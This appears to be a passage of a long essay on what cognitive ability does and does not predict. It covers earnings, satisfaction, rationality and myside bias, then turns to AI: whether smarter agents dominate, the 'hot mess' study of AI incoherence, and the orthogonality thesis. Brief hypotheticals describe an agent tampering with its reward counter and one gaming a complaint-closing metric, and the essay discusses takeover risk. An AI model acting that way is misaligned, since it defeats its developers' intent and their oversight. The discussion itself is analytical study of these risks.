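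Brown and colleagues found that greater ability almost never stopped helping or started doing harm. A straight-line relationship between ability and an outcome explained between 0.2% and about 26% of the differences between people, depending on the outcome. Allowing the line to bend explained only about another 0.1% on average, and most of the larger bends did not appear again in other cohorts or at later follow-ups. They conclude that greater ability is generally an advantage and "virtually never detrimental". Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological tests, reports similar results from its own data, except on a measure of how good an employee someone is.

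The result is strong for the range where most people fall but weaker at the very top. If the scores followed the usual bell curve, only about 1,100 of the 48,558 people had IQs above 130, and only about 65 had IQs above 145. A disadvantage that affected only these people could easily have gone unnoticed.

Swedish research seems at first to contradict Brown and colleagues. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the wages of about 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test taken at 18 or 19. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2 or 3% (Linköping University, 2023).

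Both findings can be true because they answer different questions. Brown and colleagues asked how well people of a given ability do, while the Swedish researchers asked how able people with a given income are. Imagine a law firm that hires 100 very able people and 100 less able ones. Suppose 40 of the first group and 10 of the second become partners, and the firm then draws lots to give one partner in five an enormous salary. On average, 8 very able people and 2 less able ones will get it. Very able people make up 80% of the partners with enormous salaries and 80% of the other partners, so ability levels off at the top, as it did in Sweden. Yet a very able recruit had an 8% chance of getting the enormous salary, compared with 2% for a less able one.

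The Swedish plateau suggests that something other than cognitive ability determines who gets from a high salary to a very high one. It doesn't mean that a man with a high score would have earned more if he had been less intelligent. Keuschnigg and colleagues, quoted by Fortune (2023), say that family resources or luck are more likely causes of extreme success than ability. Their data support this claim less strongly than they support the plateau itself. The University of Amsterdam (2023) acknowledges that the study measured only cognitive skills and included only Swedish men, so ambition or a talent for managing people could also explain part of the difference.

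The plateau may not exist in other countries. The economist Marko Terviö, in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), made the same comparison using Finnish men's military test scores and their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. The results looked much like the Swedish ones for the lower 90% of earners, but among the top 10%, average ability rose even faster with earnings. Average earnings also rose with ability across the whole range of scores. Terviö called his draft very preliminary, and he couldn't explain why the two countries differed. One possible reason is that he counted business income as well as wages.

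Chief executives are a useful test case because they have reached the top of a highly paid profession. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2016) looked up the military records of nearly all the men who ran Swedish companies. They combined each man's cognitive ability, height and non-cognitive ability into one measure. Non-cognitive ability covers traits such as emotional stability and the capacity to take charge. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on the combined measure. Chief executives differed most from other highly skilled professionals in their non-cognitive ability.

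Adams and colleagues conclude that the three traits seem necessary but not sufficient for becoming the head of a large company. In an earlier version of the study, they noted that the heads of large companies were in the top 0.2% for pay, a group only a twenty-fifth the size of the top 5%. The traits explained less than a quarter of the difference between these men's pay and other people's. "Necessary" may be too strong, since half of the men who ran large companies ranked below the top 5% on the traits.

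### Ability and satisfaction

People who score higher are hardly any happier. The 0.05 figure in the table comes from Kristina DeNeve and Harris Cooper's 1998 meta-analysis of 19 studies. Those studies had far fewer participants than Strenze's studies of education and income, so the estimate is less precise. Brown and colleagues cite research linking higher ability to greater life satisfaction, so there is probably a connection, but it seems weak.

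One reason may be that each step from ability to happiness is uncertain. Ability correlates at about 0.2 with income. If income also correlated at 0.2 with happiness, the link through income would produce a correlation of only 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2) between ability and happiness. The total would be much larger only if clever people were also happier for other reasons, such as better health or more interesting work.

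Satisfaction with money may be easier to predict than satisfaction with life as a whole. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, followed 5,858 British people born in a single week of 1970. Those with higher test scores at age 10 tended to have more savings at 46 (a correlation of 0.13) and to report less distress about money (−0.15). Both correlations are small, but the second matters here because it is based on the participants' own judgment of how they were managing.

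How satisfied people are also depends on what they hoped for. A clever student who dreamed of winning a Nobel Prize may be disappointed with a professorship, while her brother is delighted with the steady job near home that he wanted. If abler people tend to aim higher, they could achieve more and still be no more satisfied. This could explain the weak correlation, but the meta-analyses can't confirm it because they lack data on what people hoped for.

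### Society's goals and people's own

The main objection to relying on this research is that income and status may not be what a particular person wants. Strenze defines success as achieving something that people in a society generally consider desirable. He accepts that some people don't care about money, but says it is still worth studying because most people agree that it is important. This is reasonable in a study of social inequality, but less satisfactory when we want to know whether each person reached their own goals.

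If a barrister leaves her chambers at forty to make pots in a Welsh village and her income falls by three-quarters, she would count in Strenze's figures as a case of high ability and low earnings. But if she had wanted to do this for years, and used her intelligence to save enough money and find a cheap workshop, her ability would have helped her get what she wanted. A former colleague who hates the law, but stays because his father would be ashamed if he left, would count as a success because of his earnings.

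Mistakes of this kind can make ability look more or less useful than it is. The Swedish chief executives may be a case where it looks less useful. According to Science Norway, the researchers suggested that many of the cleverest people may not want to run a company, because the money doesn't make up for the pressure and uncertainty. If so, they are absent from the top jobs because of their preferences rather than a lack of ability.

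The same outcome can mean opposite things for different people. A small debt, for example, might be a sign of either frustration or comfort. Gladstone and Barrett found that people with low scores and people with high scores both tended to owe less than those in the middle. They suggest that some people with low ability can't get credit, while some with high ability don't need it.

The objection is limited, however, because money is useful for many purposes, including making pots, and education gives people a wider choice of work. Good health and a long life, which are also somewhat more common among people with high scores, help with almost any plan. People who have more of these things are usually better able to get what they want, whatever that is. The research is therefore fairly good evidence that cognitive ability helps people acquire these things, but only indirect evidence that they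 use them to reach their own goals.

A more direct study would ask people at twenty what they wanted most, and ask them again at forty whether they had got it. The results would still be hard to interpret. Someone who wants only a garden is more likely to succeed than someone who wants to be prime minister, so the researchers would have to allow for the difficulty of each goal. They would also have to decide how to treat people who had changed their minds. Kulikowski and Ganzach observe that people and cultures differ over which outcomes are important, and that ability may affect income and status differently from satisfaction or a sense of meaning.

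### Do the cleverest people dominate?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used humans as an example to argue against the fear that highly intelligent machines would take control. He says that the smartest people generally don't want to dominate others, and that the people in charge are often not the smartest. The first claim is about what intelligent people want, and the second is about what they achieve.

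The evidence gives the second claim some support. Ability has a correlation of 0.25 with becoming a group's leader, so cleverer people are more likely to lead, but many leaders are less clever than some of their followers. Kulikowski and Ganzach also describe a study in which people thought best of leaders whose intelligence was about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, and less well of those above that level. Very clever leaders may be hard to understand or seem remote. This is a rare example of a benefit that declines at high levels of intelligence, though it concerns followers' opinions of a leader rather than the leader's performance.

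Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has argued that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein looks large only because we usually compare people with other people. On a scale that also included mice and chimpanzees, the two would be close together. If he is right, the weak connection between intelligence and power among people is little evidence of what a much larger difference in intelligence would do. Similarly, height may not predict points very well among professional basketball players, who are nearly all very tall, but a team of ten-year-olds would lose every game against them.

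There is no common test for people and chimpanzees, so nobody can say exactly how much more the two species differ in intelligence than people differ from each other. People also differ from chimpanzees in having language and inherited tools, and a person alone in a forest without tools might do worse than a chimpanzee. But inventing those tools took intelligence, and whether chimpanzees survive in the wild now depends largely on what people decide to do.

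The comparison is a weaker reply to LeCun's first claim, that intelligent people don't generally want to dominate. People took over most of the chimpanzees' forests because they wanted timber and farmland, not because they wanted to rule chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees could not stop them.

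## Why able people still fail at their own aims

A person can have all the intelligence a goal requires and still not use it. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, who has spent much of his career on such failures, thinks intelligence tests overlook them because the tests measure only part of good thinking. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, call people rational if their beliefs fit the evidence and their actions suit their own goals and beliefs. No common intelligence test measures this directly, so an able person could be rather irrational.

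### Three ways to get the wrong answer

One of Stanovich and West's examples concerns a virus that infects one person in 1,000. A test detects the virus in everyone who has it, but also comes out positive for 5% of the people who don't. If a person picked at random tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus?

The most common answer is 95%, which is far too high. Of every 1,000 people, one has the virus and tests positive. The test also comes back positive for 5% of the other 999, or about 50 people. So only one in 51 people who test positive is infected, or about 2%.

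Suppose Ada, Ben and Carl all answer 95%. Ada could have solved the problem easily, but 95% came to mind at once and she saw no reason to check it. Ben suspected that the rarity of the virus mattered and tried to work out how, but he lost track of the numbers and went back to his first answer. Carl thought hard and was good at arithmetic, but he had never learned that the rarity of a disease affects what a positive test means.

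Only Ben's failure is mainly a lack of the capacity that intelligence tests measure. In Progress Focused's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009), Stanovich attributes that capacity to the "algorithmic mind", and the disposition to stop and think, which Ada lacked, to the "reflective mind". Carl lacked "mindware", Stanovich's word for the rules, knowledge and strategies that people can retrieve from memory. *A Taxonomy of Bias* gives the example of a paediatrician who testified that the odds against two infants in one family dying of sudden infant death syndrome were 73 million to 1. He had multiplied the odds for one death by themselves, which is correct only if the two deaths are independent. Siblings share genes and a home, so a second death may be much more likely than he assumed. As a qualified doctor, he presumably had enough intelligence to understand this.

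Ada's mistake is common even among able people. In a well-known puzzle by Shane Frederick, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people say 10p, which would make the bat £1.10 and the total £1.20. Frederick found that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, though they could surely do the sum.

However, able people don't always have to overrule a first impression. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, describe a 2018 experiment in which people with higher test scores were more likely to get reasoning problems right on their first, intuitive attempt. They may have practised the correct method so often that it has become automatic. Intelligence could therefore help people be rational partly by making good habits easier to acquire.

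### Which errors become rarer with ability

Stanovich and West report correlations of about 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. With correlations of that size, if we tested 100 pairs of people like Anna and Beth from the earlier example, with IQs of 115 and 100, the person with the higher IQ would do better in about 56 to 60 of the pairs.

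Other errors seem to have almost nothing to do with ability. Marginal Revolution's *Keith Stanovich and what IQ is good for* (2009) quotes an abstract by the same two psychologists that lists about a dozen errors unrelated to ability in seven studies. They include framing effects, as when patients like an operation better if the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. They also include the sunk-cost effect, as when someone sits through a dreadful film because the ticket was expensive, and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects people's estimates.

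The design of the experiments explains much of the difference. Stanovich and West found that framing effects and anchoring were independent of intelligence when each participant saw only one version of a problem. Patients can notice that the two descriptions of the operation are equivalent only if they read both, and clever patients are then probably more likely to notice. Ability seems to help most when something alerts people to the need for careful thought, which often doesn't happen in everyday life.

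Burgoyne and colleagues found a closer connection. They gave 331 people four tests of rationality and a set of cognitive tests, then used a statistical method that reduces random error by estimating what several tests have in common. The correlation between rationality and general intelligence was 0.54, which means that differences in one account for about 29% of the differences in the other. Their participants also varied widely in ability, whereas many of Stanovich's were university students. Correlations are usually weaker in a group of similar people.

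That study tested only how well people reason about probabilities and check hypotheses, so it does not show whether intelligence protects them from other kinds of error. The best-studied of these is the habit of favouring one's own side.

### Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to judge, produce and test evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Stanovich's research group demonstrated it in American students. When students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. When other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median in ability were just as biased as those below it.

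In another experiment with similar results, the psychologist David Perkins asked people to write down arguments about a controversial question. More intelligent people came up with more arguments, but intelligence was much less related to how many went against the writer's own opinion. A clever smoker could likewise think of many reasons to doubt the research on lung cancer without looking for reasons to believe it.

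People can set their opinions aside when an experimenter tells them to, and abler people do this better. Suppose the premises are that all smoked things are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked. It follows that cigarettes are good for the health, although this is false. When told to assume the premises are true, abler people are more likely to see that the conclusion follows. They can reason against their own beliefs, but they seem no more inclined than others to do so without the instruction.

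What looks like myside bias is sometimes reasonable. A physicist is right to examine a claim about a perpetual motion machine more severely than a report of an ordinary engine, because she already has excellent evidence against it. The car experiment largely avoids this problem, since both groups read the same statistic. Even so, some students may have thought they understood American roads better than German ones, or that Germans should decide for themselves.

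### Motivated numeracy

The law professor Dan Kahan suspected that ability might make the bias worse. With Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic, he measured how well about 1,100 American adults reasoned with numbers, then showed some of them these results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

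Only 75% of those who used the cream got better (223 out of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107 out of 128). The cream seems to work at first sight because 223 is by far the biggest number. Other participants saw the same four numbers as results from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, with crime going down or up. Kahan and his colleagues also swapped the column headings for half the participants, so that the correct answer sometimes favoured the cream or the ban and sometimes didn't.

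More numerate people were better at interpreting the figures on the cream. With the handgun figures, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. The most numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among the least numerate, the gap was 25 points. Kahan's explanation is that people look harder at the figures only when they dislike their first impression, and that those who are good with numbers then discover it was wrong.

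Other researchers have had trouble repeating this famous result. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people's opinions affected their reasoning, but did not find that the effect was larger among the numerate. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 western Europeans with figures about immigration. They say they reproduced the effect, but they found no evidence that highly numerate people were more polarised, which was the most surprising part of Kahan's claim.

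*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several more studies that failed to find the effect. One is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), whose researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance. Another, from 2023, tried to correct the faults that critics had found in earlier replications and still did not find the effect. So it is doubtful that numeracy makes people more biased. Many more experiments support the more modest claim that ability gives little protection against myside bias.

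Kahan doesn't think people who reason this way are necessarily failing. One voter's opinion on handguns has practically no effect on the law, but a voter who changes their mind could lose friends. If someone cares more about keeping friends than being right, the bias may serve their goals well. This defense doesn't apply to the smoker if he wants to live to see his grandchildren, because his health depends on whether he is right.

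### Decision-making skill and bad outcomes

Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff developed tests of decision-making competence, which measure skills such as resisting framing effects and judging how much one knows. In 2007 they compared people's scores with an inventory of bad outcomes in their lives. Burgoyne and colleagues report that people who made poorer decisions on the tests had worse outcomes, even after the analysis controlled for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Later research linked low decision-making competence to bankruptcy.

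In Scientific American's *Why Do Smart People Do Foolish Things?*, the psychologist Heather Butler describes her study comparing critical thinking and intelligence as predictors of misfortune. Participants took a test of critical thinking skills, such as analysing arguments and judging probabilities. They also reported which misfortunes on a list had happened to them, such as forgetting an exam, being arrested for drink-driving or owing more than $5,000 on credit cards. People who were strong in either intelligence or critical thinking reported fewer misfortunes, but critical thinking was the better predictor, though Butler doesn't give the size of the difference in the article.

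These inventories reflect people's own goals better than income does, because hardly anyone wants to be arrested or go bankrupt. But Butler's list includes cheating on a long-term partner, which some people want to do and don't regret. The outcomes also depend on opportunity, since a person with no credit card can't run up a debt on one, however bad his decisions are.

A more serious objection is that the two kinds of test overlap, as the correlation of 0.54 suggests. If only intelligence mattered, but a short intelligence test measured it badly, a test of critical thinking would pick up some of the intelligence that the first test missed. It would seem to predict misfortunes even after the researchers controlled for intelligence. Better measurement of both would reduce this problem. But people who think carefully may also be more cautious or conscientious, and those traits could keep them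 out of trouble however well they reason.

### Goals that people state but barely pursue

People often make mistakes about their goals even when they face nothing that looks like a reasoning problem. In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), Anna Salamon asks why so many people spend years on a goal without looking for a good way to reach it. Some take long training courses to earn more, but never spend a few hours comparing salaries. Others type with two fingers for hours every day and don't try a typing course. Salamon was replying to a writer who had imagined an aspiring comedian preparing by watching old *Garfield* cartoons.

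Salamon compares this to an eight-year-old taking a calculus test. The child fails because nearly every possible answer is wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones, not because he secretly fears success. Most ways of pursuing a goal are similarly ineffective, and she thinks that neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard towards the few that work well. People don't automatically ask what exactly they want, how they could tell whether they were getting closer, or how others have managed it. They seldom try several methods and keep the best. More often they do something they associate with the goal, as the comedian does when he watches something funny.

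This is a guess based on everyday observation, and Salamon presents it as one. Two other explanations may account for some of her cases. First, looking for a better method takes time and effort, so it can be sensible to keep using one that works tolerably well. But that hardly justifies spending years on a course without spending an afternoon looking up salaries. Second, the stated goal may not be the real one. If the comedian mostly wants to enjoy his evenings while thinking of himself as a comedian, watching cartoons is a good choice.

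### Weakness of will

People also fail when they know what they should do. Salamon understands that a glass floor in a tall building will hold her and that ice cream is unhealthy, but this knowledge doesn't automatically change what she feels drawn to do. Philosophers call it weakness of will when someone freely does one thing while judging that another would be better. Socrates, in Plato's *Protagoras*, denied that this ever happens. He thought people who choose the worse option have miscalculated, perhaps because a nearby pleasure looks bigger than it is. If he were right, learning to calculate better should prevent such choices.

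Psychologists have a model of how such a choice can come about without any miscalculation. It gives a reward a value that falls steeply at first as the delay increases, and then more slowly:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

Here A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay, and k measures the person's impatience. Suppose a party is worth 10 to a student and passing an exam three days later is worth 25, and she can't do both. Let k be 1, with the delay in days. Ten days before the party, its value to her is 10/11, or about 0.9, and the value of passing is 25/14, or about 1.8, so she resolves to stay in and revise. On the night of the party, its value is 10 and the value of passing is only 25/4, or 6.25, so she goes out. If each day's delay had instead reduced a reward's value by a fixed percentage, she would have kept to her plan, because the ratio between the two values would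 have stayed the same.

The student may have foreseen all this and still go to the party. Her intelligence can help if she uses it early enough, for instance by giving her ticket away a week in advance. This is Schelling's commitment again, except that she has to outwit herself. On the night, she can also use her intelligence to persuade herself that one party won't matter. Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray's 2008 meta-analysis found that more intelligent people tend to be more patient about rewards, but the correlation was only about 0.23.

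### Whether abler agents are more coherent

An agent is coherent if its behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a stable set of goals. A person who saves for a house all week and gambles the money away on Saturday is incoherent, and wastes effort as a result. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, an idea he called the hot mess theory. One might expect the opposite, since incoherence wastes effort that an intelligent agent could save.

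His evidence was a small survey. One group of people ranked animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. In general, the more intelligent the first group thought an entity was, the less coherent the second group thought it was. This was a clever way to explore the idea, but it measured impressions. People know far more about the contradictions in a famous person's life than in an ant's. An agent with many goals may also look confused to an observer who has noticed only one of them.

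Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so its squared error of 4 comes entirely from variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, even though the second model's error is smaller.

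The researchers tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which alone could explain this, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

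Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Averaging several answers to one question reduced the variance, as expected from statistical theory, but an agent usually can't do this with irreversible actions.

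Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their experiments support this only for certain kinds of failure. They chose tasks with clear right answers, and believe that the training objective for these tasks was close to what the developers intended. Where the training objective is badly specified, they worry that systematic errors (bias) would dominate as models improve. For example, an agent trained to maximise the number of complaints closed might become very reliable at closing them without solving anyone's problem.

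It is also unclear how much these measurements have to do with goals. A student who doesn't know the answer to a hard question might guess B today and D tomorrow. Her errors would be highly incoherent by this measure, even though she wants to pass the exam on both days.

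## The orthogonality thesis and the case for it

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a machine could be intelligent, coherent and very good at getting what it wants, and still want nothing except to count the sand on Boracay. He writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, as on a graph, so one can move along either without moving along the other. Each point on Bostrom's graph represents a possible agent with a certain level of intelligence and a certain goal.

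He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent agent might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An agent may also need some intelligence to have a goal at all, since the goal must be connected to how it makes decisions. Engraving "bring about world peace" on a thermostat doesn't give it that goal. And an intelligent mind that can alter itself and strongly wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

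Armstrong says that the thesis is false if taken literally. He rules out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any other final goal. These exceptions make little difference to the sand-counter, because its goal is simple and has nothing to do with its intelligence.

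### Four claims under one name

Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", so the name suggests that an agent's intelligence tells us nothing about what it is likely to want. Bostrom's thesis doesn't imply this. It is one of four claims that are easy to confuse:

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| An intelligent sand-counter is possible. | A contradiction in the idea, or a law of nature that rules it out |
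| People could build one. | Proof that every method would fail |
| Building one is no harder than building any other intelligent agent. | Evidence that it would need extra machinery, or would plan less well |
| We should expect intelligent agents to have goals as strange as this. | Evidence that the agents people actually build mostly have familiar goals |

Showing that an intelligent agent could have counting sand as its goal does little to show that we should expect such agents. A fair coin could land heads a hundred times in a row, for example, but this is extremely unlikely.

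Bostrom's thesis concerns only what is possible. He notes that even people who knew how to make a machine superintelligent might find it hard to give it a particular goal. He also thinks that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human values, but that claim is separate from the thesis.

He also thinks we can often predict an agent's goals. Competent designers will give a machine the goal they intended, and a machine copied from a human brain may inherit that person's motives. Someone could therefore accept the thesis and still expect most intelligent machines to have ordinary goals, because their builders will want them to. Armstrong likewise says the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

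### Hume on belief and desire

An opponent of the thesis might argue like this:

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent will come to believe that it ought to relieve suffering.
2. Anyone who believes this will want to act on it.
3. Therefore, a sufficiently intelligent agent will want to relieve suffering, whatever else it wants.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have rejected the second step. He thought a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. For example, a man who believes the last train leaves at ten will leave the pub to catch it only if he wants to go home. On this view, believing that an act is right would move an agent only if it already wanted to do what is right.

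Hume's view defeats this argument against the thesis but doesn't prove the thesis, because intelligence and desire could be connected in some other way. For instance, if no brain could become intelligent without being curious, every intelligent creature would want to find things out, even if Hume was right about belief.

The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, and Bostrom describes three ways. An agent's moral belief might move it less strongly than a competing desire, so that a sand-counter felt drawn to help a drowning man but kept counting. An extremely intelligent agent might never acquire the belief. Or an agent might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, yet still be very effective at bringing about a certain result.

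A sand-counter that feels drawn to help has two final goals, even if one is always stronger, so the reply about stronger desires doesn't show that an intelligent agent could want only to count sand. The second goal would matter whenever the sand-counter could save the man without interrupting its count.

The reply about missing beliefs depends on how agents acquire moral beliefs. If they can work out what is right by reasoning, as they would prove a theorem, a good enough reasoner who looked into it would presumably find the answer. The alien machine is easier to imagine, because a chess program already chooses good moves without believing that chess is worth winning. But chess programs are narrow, and opponents of the thesis could doubt that a generally intelligent machine would work the same way.

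These replies don't require every goal to be reasonable. Philosophers who think some preferences are irrational in themselves, as Derek Parfit did, can still accept the thesis because it is about intelligence rather than rationality.

### Agents made to order

Armstrong asks which agents could exist, leaving moral philosophy aside. His first argument uses AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. A reward signal can represent any measurable goal, for example by giving a reward for each grain counted. AIXI pursues whatever reward it receives, and Armstrong takes it to be at least as successful as any other agent, apart from a fixed margin. So for every measurable goal, there is in theory an extremely capable agent that pursues it.

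This argument has two weaknesses. First, AIXI's success is less certain because Leike and Hutter proved that it can do very badly with an unfortunate reference machine. Second, Yudkowsky points out in *Orthogonality Thesis* that a version of AIXI that needs only finite computing power can have goals only about its own sensory data, such as the reward signal, so it might tamper with the counter and ignore the sand. The argument therefore shows that intelligence can serve any reward, which is not quite the same as showing that it can serve any goal.

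AIXI is impossible to build, so Armstrong then imagines an agent with AIXI's unlimited resources trying to design a machine that shares its goal and could exist in our world. If it succeeded, its design would describe a possible real agent. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that, for some goal, even this designer would fail, a human society with a million years and huge resources would also fail, and no course of training or evolution could produce such an agent.

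Armstrong adds that if the thesis were false, even a rich society determined to achieve the goal would be unable to, which he finds especially hard to believe. A country that had to count Boracay's sand or be destroyed could surely organise the work. However, its people would be counting to survive, so the example doesn't show that counting could be an intelligent agent's final goal. To solve this, Armstrong puts the threat and the threatened agent inside one machine. One part checks the count and punishes the other when it falls behind. The machine as a whole reliably counts sand, although one could still describe it as a frightened agent with a guard.

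Armstrong argues that people could build machines with a wide range of goals. He starts with the variety of human motives, from those of saints to those of serial killers. If people can build a machine as intelligent as a human, they can presumably give it any goal that some human has had. For machines more intelligent than humans, he imagines an "oracle" that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A less intelligent machine with any goal could ask the oracle about each of its options and choose the best. Together, the machine and the oracle would make a superintelligent agent with that goal.

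However, the less intelligent machine must think of the options to put to the oracle. A weak chess player could ask a grandmaster about every legal move, because there are usually only a few dozen, but nobody could list every possible plan for running a company. The oracle would therefore have to suggest plans as well as judge them, and an opponent of the thesis might doubt that anything could do this well without goals of its own.

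Armstrong distinguishes two ways his conclusion about superintelligent machines could be wrong. "Convergence" would mean that all the superintelligent machines people could design would end up with one of a few goals. "Incompleteness" would mean only that they could not have certain large classes of goals. His case against convergence is strong. Designers who suspected it would try hard to prevent it, and if they failed to give a machine the goal they wanted, it is unclear why their failures should all produce the same few goals. He admits his case against incompleteness is weaker, though incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis. He also says he has made the thesis more likely for agents people could build, but hasn't proved it.

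### Paid to make paperclips

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would still remember to eat, and we would do research if it led to better factories. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without being paid.

The weak form of his thesis is that such an agent is possible. The strong form is that it need not be complicated, inefficient or defective, and that the only difficulty it faces is making paperclips. Some goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, are impossible for any agent, however intelligent.

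His main argument for the strong form is that planning consists of answering factual questions. The agent has to work out how many paperclips each action would produce and find one that would produce a lot. It can do both without having any opinion on whether paperclips matter. A human paid to make paperclips would need the same facts as a machine that makes them without pay, so planning itself doesn't favour one goal over another.

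The strong form could be false. Perhaps an intelligent agent would fail to notice that paperclips are pointless only if it had a blind spot that made it a worse planner. Yudkowsky also accepts that any special difficulty in keeping an unusual goal, or in passing it on to a successor, would count against the strong form.

Another possible difficulty is how the agent becomes intelligent. The humans in Yudkowsky's example learned about metal and machinery partly because they were curious. He replies that an agent without curiosity would still do science, because it would see that science leads to more paperclips. This is convincing for an agent that already knows how useful knowledge is. But a baby doesn't know this, and plays with everything in reach because it enjoys playing. If machines also needed something like curiosity to become intelligent, they might keep it as a second final goal.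 The strong form is therefore more plausible as a claim about how a finished agent thinks than about how easily anyone could produce one.

Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of a million possible descriptions, so it would be rash to claim that none of them has a given property. This argument would work equally well for almost any property, and it supports only the claim that strange agents are possible. It doesn't show that they are likely, because that depends on how minds are selected as well as how many are possible. Far more books of gibberish are possible than novels, but bookshops mostly sell novels because people choose what to print.

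### Ability, character and crime

If intelligence pushed people towards certain goals, we might expect more intelligent people to differ in character from others. Armstrong observes that eminent scientists have included the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological weapons experiments on prisoners. These examples show that people of great ability can have very different goals, but they don't show how often this happens.

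In *Personality and Intelligence* (2022), Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues combined 272 studies of 162,636 people. The table shows some of the correlations they found and the chance, calculated as before, that Anna (IQ 115) would score higher on each trait than Beth (IQ 100).

| Trait | Correlation with ability | Chance that Anna scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | 0.25 | 57% |
| Openness to experience | 0.17 | 55% |
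| Honesty and humility | 0.02 | 51% |
| Agreeableness | 0.00 | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.02 | 49% |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 | 48% |

Intelligence has little connection with agreeableness, which includes kindness and cooperation, or with the honesty and humility scale, which includes fairness and a lack of greed. It is more closely connected with interest in ideas, possibly because people come to enjoy what they are good at. If a girl who finds algebra easy grows to love it for its own sake, her intelligence has helped to give her a new final goal.

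One estimate linking ability to compassion depends almost entirely on a single survey. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, report a correlation of 0.26 between the two after correcting for measurement error. About 354,500 of the 357,600 people behind this figure came from Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. When Stanek and Ones left it out, in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, the correlation fell to −0.01. The link in Project Talent may be real, but even a survey this large may reflect the peculiarities of its own questionnaire.

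*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, also found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and the unpleasant traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and overall psychopathy, although one component of psychopathy had a small negative correlation with intelligence.

Crime is more clearly linked to cognitive ability. According to *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, lower scores are associated with more crime in both official records and self-reports, and the link appears stronger for violent and repeated offences. Early research described in *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* found that young offenders had IQs about 8 points lower than other young people. The gap was 17 points for those whose serious misbehaviour began in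 childhood and persisted, but 1 point for those who misbehaved only in adolescence.

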